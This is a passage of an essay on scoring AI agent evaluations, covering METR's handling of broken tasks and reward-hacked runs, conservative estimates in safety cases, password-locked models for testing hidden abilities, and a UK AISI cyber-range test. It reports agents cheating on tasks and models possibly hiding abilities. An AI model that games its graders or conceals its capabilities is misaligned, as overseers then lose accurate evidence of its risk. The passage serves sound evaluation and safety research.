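METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. The first row follows its standard method, which gives no credit for ability the agent would have shown in an honest attempt. The last row gives full credit for work the agent didn't do. Discarding the runs avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. The curve then had little data to constrain it for long tasks, and the upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

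METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the tasks also affect how often a model cheats. Evaluators could therefore treat some of these runs like spurious failures by closing the loophole or clarifying the instructions, rerunning the task, and scoring the honest attempt. This would take more work than relabelling, but it could supply the missing data on long tasks.

In the end, METR relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models on software and research tasks, and that it would not enable fully automated AI research. This is weaker support than a direct measurement would have been, because OpenAI supplied the scores and the long-term trend cannot show whether a particular model departs from it.

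METR published an update to its suite in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that take people far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended tasks. Having more long tasks should reduce the influence of any single faulty one. But people have to judge the results of many open-ended tasks, so evaluators may disagree more often about whether a run succeeded.

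### Which estimate a safety argument needs

In an argument that a model lacks a dangerous ability, counting a spurious failure as real understates the risk, while excusing a real failure overstates it. Understating the risk is the worse error because it can lead a developer to release a dangerous model without enough protection. Such an argument should therefore use the highest estimate of the model's ability that any reasonable treatment of the disputed runs would give.

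Suppose the developer of the second agent in the invented example has promised extra safeguards for any model with a horizon of 10 hours or more. The agent's horizon is 8 hours if evaluators count the broken tasks as failures and about 9 if they exclude them. But if the agent could do all three tasks, its horizon is 12 hours. The developer should repair the tasks and run them again before claiming that the model is below the threshold. If the agent still always fails them, the original 8 hours is correct.

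METR's example protocol also treats sampling error conservatively. If a safety case requires 95% confidence that a model is below a threshold, and the interval includes the threshold, evaluators can either repeat all the tasks until the interval is below the threshold, correcting for early stopping, or treat the model as above it. Repetition helps only with random variation, though. A task with a broken grader will fail on every repeat, and the interval may narrow around the wrong value.

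METR's risk assessment for Codex-Max shows how corrections can affect a safety conclusion. METR asked whether, within six months, OpenAI's models might speed up AI research more than tenfold or be able to survive and acquire resources without humans. Its high estimate, the 97.5th percentile of the projected trend, was a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR considered even a 20-hour horizon too short for either threat.

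Raising the projected horizon by 28% to correct for the seven tasks gives about 17 hours, which is still below 20 and therefore within METR's margin. Also counting reward hacks as successes gives about 26 hours by the same rough scaling, which exceeds that margin. Since METR had confirmed the 14 hacks as unambiguous cheating, 17 hours is the more reasonable figure. METR concluded that neither correction would change its overall assessment.

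Sometimes evaluators have no upper estimate they can defend. METR could not put an upper bound on the capabilities of o1-preview and o1-mini because a small amount of work on the scaffold had produced large gains, and many of the remaining failures still looked fixable. The models' measured scores were unremarkable and alone would have given no sign of new risk.

Under METR's elicitation guidelines, evaluators must not use their discretion over runs to lower the total score. Rescoring reward hacks lowers it, which is a reason to publish the score both with and without the rescoring, as METR did for Codex-Max. The guidelines also describe how an outside reviewer could check the remaining failures. If a similar failure appeared on the development tasks, the reviewer should normally find that the evaluators had tried to fix it or had already dealt with the five largest causes of failure.

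The guidelines include two further checks on whether evaluators would notice a hidden ability. First, evaluators can apply the whole procedure to a "password-locked" model, which shows an ability only when the prompt contains a certain password. If they conclude that this model lacks the ability, they might make the same mistake with a new model. Second, another team can try to improve the score substantially after the evaluation. A large, quick gain would show that the first team had missed something.

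Overstating a risk also does harm, such as delaying a useful model. METR's protocol limits this harm by suggesting that a developer who crosses an early threshold should often pause and build better evaluations before taking more expensive measures. It also warns that developers would then be under pressure to design new tests that produce the result they want. The same danger arises when someone declares a task broken after seeing the result.

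Evaluators who want to claim that a model is dangerous should instead use the lower estimate and check whether unintended help contributed to the successes. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a December report on the UK AI Security Institute's tests of models on a simulated company network with strong defences. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra gained administrative control of the research systems in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. A router fault had let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The institute had also turned off one Windows security feature, and nobody was defending the network. The successes are therefore weaker evidence that these models could break into a real company.

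If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantages, its failures are stronger evidence that it could not pass this test. But the institute noted that better scaffolding, a larger budget or human guidance could improve results. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours, so a 24-hour limit would have turned at least half of its successes into failures. A reader who saw only the pass rate could then have badly underestimated the model.

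### Do benchmarks already overstate ability?

One objection to using the higher estimate is that benchmark scores already exaggerate what agents can do in practice. METR accepts much of this, and in its Codex-Max assessment it treated benchmark results as a rough upper bound on real-world ability, noting that earlier agents could solve many hour-long coding tasks but made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party.

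Tests on real software projects support the objection. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an agent whose code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed manual review. *METR Research Update* examined 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and found that working code often had poor test coverage, formatting or general quality. The sample was small, and the agents date from early 2025, so the gap between passing tests and passing review may have changed. METR's note suggests that some gap may persist because developers can train models on any kind of task that a program can grade.

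In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that the gap is growing, using data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He finds that the 80%-reliability horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. These data reflect actual work more closely than a benchmark does, but they can also include spurious failures, such as when an agent lacks access to a file or a colleague's request is unclear.

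METR's November update found a similar weakness in judgement. Newsroom America reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Whether this exaggeration offsets missed spurious failures depends on the threat. Poor code quality matters a lot if the concern is that AI will automate research, because someone has to build on the code later. It matters much less in a cyberattack, where untidy code can steal a password just as well. Real networks may still be harder to attack than simulated ones for other reasons, such as human defenders.

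The two errors could differ greatly in size even for the same threat, so evaluators shouldn't assume they cancel out. Evaluators could measure both on one set of tasks by having people judge whether the passed runs produced usable work, and by fixing what caused the failures that look spurious and rerunning those tasks.
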